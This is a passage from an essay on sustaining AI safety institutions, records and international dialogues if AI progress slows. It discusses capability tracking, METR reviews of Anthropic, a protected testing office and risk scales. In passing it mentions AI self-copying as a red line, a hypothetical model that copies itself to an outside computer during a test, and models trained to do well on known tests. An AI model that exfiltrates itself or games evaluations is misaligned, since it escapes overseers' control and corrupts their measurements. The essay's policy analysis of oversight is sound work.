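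Second Thoughts makes a similar point about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large US climate law of 2022. Much of its detailed wording came from organizations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know politicians and their staff. Such organizations can keep a bill ready after its sponsor retires, so donors who expect a delay should support them more than any one politician.

A lawmaker who champions AI rules also faces opponents that asteroid lawmakers never had. Companies with a lot to lose can pay for campaigns against that lawmaker, and one defeat may scare off others. Few voters would notice in a quiet decade.

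### A record of what AI can do

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If progress slowed, governments would want to know, and only a long record would let them tell a slowdown from a few disappointing models.

The formula for detecting a trend in carbon dioxide gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to detect a delay. Suppose the yearly rise falls from 14 points to 7, the monthly noise is 3 points and each month's noise strongly resembles the last (φ = 0.8). Then n = (3.3 × 3/7 × 3)^(2/3), or about 2.6 years. If Epoch AI had to replace its tests halfway through without a good comparison between old and new, detection would take about 4 years. The noise figures are guesses, but it would probably take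 two or three years to be sure a delay had begun.

AI researchers constantly have to replace tests because models become too capable for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason is cost. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take a person, and its estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. At $150 an hour, timing one programmer on 100 four-minute tasks costs $1,000, while 100 twelve-hour tasks cost $180,000. A delay would help because tests would stay useful for longer.

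Changes in who takes part can also spoil a comparison. When METR (2026) repeated its study of how much AI speeds up programmers, it paid them $50 an hour instead of $150, and they tended to leave out the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably too low.

The most serious objection to the index is that it tracks ability rather than danger. A model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time, and developers can train it to do well on a known test. A record of misbehavior would be closer to what governments need. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it hoped to start tracking models' unintended behavior over time. Whoever does this should begin soon, because nobody can collect data for missed years later. They should also keep some old tests running alongside the new ones.

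### An office outside the sales department

A permanent office for AI safety would need a legal duty, its own budget line, permanent posts and access to senior officials. Planetary defense has obtained these only in part.

The American institute is also part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. An official who wants to delay a profitable AI model must therefore persuade superiors whose main job is to promote such products. Arms controllers had the same trouble at the State Department. A director who could take a warning directly to the White House would be harder to silence.

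However, a permanent office with a fixed legal duty might spend thirty years testing chatbots while the danger moved to some other kind of system, and its staff would have a reason to keep finding risks. Legislators could address much of this by defining the duty broadly and requiring an outside review every five years. The office is still worth creating, because the alternative is to assemble one during an emergency.

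### Scientists from China and the West

The closest thing to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in October 2023. Its conveners include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI should help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

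The case for continuing the dialogues is that they are cheap and might be hard to restart after a crisis between the two countries. If they continue, governments that later want an agreement will have people who already know one another and have discussed what to ban. Scientists maintained such contact for decades through Pugwash, though its effect on treaties is uncertain. Participants in the dialogues issue more public statements than Pugwash did, which spreads their conclusions but may discourage them from exploring ideas that would embarrass their governments.

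The physicists at Pugwash also understood the weapons as well as anyone, and governments controlled them. Professors today may not know what the leading companies have built, and a company can ignore them even if its government listens. These differences are a strong reason to doubt that the dialogues will have as much influence as Pugwash may have had, and to invite people from the companies. The organizers will also need younger scientists, since a thirty-year wait would outlast most of the founders, such as Yao, who was born in 1946.

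### No Torino scale for AI

AI researchers can't calculate the chance or size of a disaster the way astronomers can for an asteroid, so a scale from 0 to 10 would make their guesses look more precise than they are.

Even a single company's threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of internal data. By contrast, the three centers that assessed asteroid 2024 YR4 when it was discovered nearly agreed on the odds of impact.

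The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a scale on which a level 8 technology is as important as electricity and a level 10 technology is as important as the rise of humans. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. But the scale measures importance, whether good or bad, so it can't serve as a warning.

Governments could instead agree on a few events that would require a fixed response. For example, if a model copied itself to an outside computer during a test, the developer would have to tell the government within a day. The public would then have no common way to compare alarms, and newspapers would probably choose the most frightening description. But a poor scale could do more harm, because people who saw it fail would be slower to trust a better one.

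### Admitting mistakes

A delay would make some of today's forecasts look like false alarms. Digg reported that Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. A 65% forecast should fail about one time in three, but if this one does, many people will conclude that AI scientists exaggerate. Forecasters can best protect their credibility by publishing probabilities, keeping the old ones visible and explaining every change.

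Some forecasters already do this. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the past estimates of its researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. His median date for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020 (both reconstructed from other forecasts), and 2029 by August 2021. The list shows how quickly such estimates can move, and that they could move back. After an outside critic found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented a survey question, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the survey.

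METR also criticizes companies in public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic let METR publish this criticism, and so was more open with its critics than Phil Jones was with his.

Company secrets limit how open AI safety work can be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This is a respectable reason, because publishing the evidence might speed up the progress that worries people. But without it, outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis the way Muir Russell's team repeated the analysis of the temperature record. A government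 reviewer with full access could check the secret part, and everyone else should publish their data and mistakes in full.

### A testing institute in 2037

Suppose a country opens an AI testing institute in 2027 with 200 staff and $60 million a year. AI then improves slowly for ten years, and the government changes twice. The table follows two versions of the institute. The first is set up by ministerial order and depends on goodwill. The second has a legal duty, its own budget line and outside customers.

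| Year | What happens | Institute that depends on goodwill | Institute with a law and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The institute opens | Developers share unreleased models voluntarily | Developers must share them |
| 2030 | A new government wants faster growth | Two developers stop sharing | Ministers cut the budget, but the sharing continues |
| 2033 | AI share prices have collapsed | Donors stop paying, and staff on loan return to their companies | Banks and the army still pay for reliability tests |
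| 2035 | A second new government wants savings | Ministers merge it into another agency, where six testers remain | Ministers cut it to 40 people but can't close it without a vote |
| 2037 | A new technique makes AI far more capable | The six have no continuous record to compare it with | The 40 compare it with ten years of results |

The protected institute faces its hardest question in 2035, when a minister asks what it has found. An honest director would have to say that it has found nothing catastrophic, but could also show that it had examined 93% of the most powerful new models, that its tests had led to fixes for faults in banks' software, and that its record had shown the slowdown early enough for the government to relax some rules. The last result would help most, because people are more likely to believe an institute's warnings if it sometimes reports good news too.

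Legal protection has limits: the State Department's layoffs in 2025 emptied an office that Congress had created by law, and ministers could empty a legally protected institute in the same way without a vote. Paying customers can also come to determine what an institute works on, so the law should reserve perhaps a quarter of staff time for keeping long-term records and studying dangers that no customer cares about.

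Staff turnover matters as much as the budget. If 15% of staff leave each year, about 20% of the original team will remain after ten years. This does little harm if newcomers arrive steadily and learn from colleagues, but a two-year hiring freeze would shrink the team by 28% and leave no newcomers to learn the work.

The 40 people in the protected version would cost about $12 million a year at the same cost per person. If each experienced tester can train two newcomers a year, and newcomers can start training others after a year, the team triples every year. The institute would need about a year and a half to grow from 40 people back to 200. It would need more than three years if it started from six, which could be too long if AI had started to improve quickly again.
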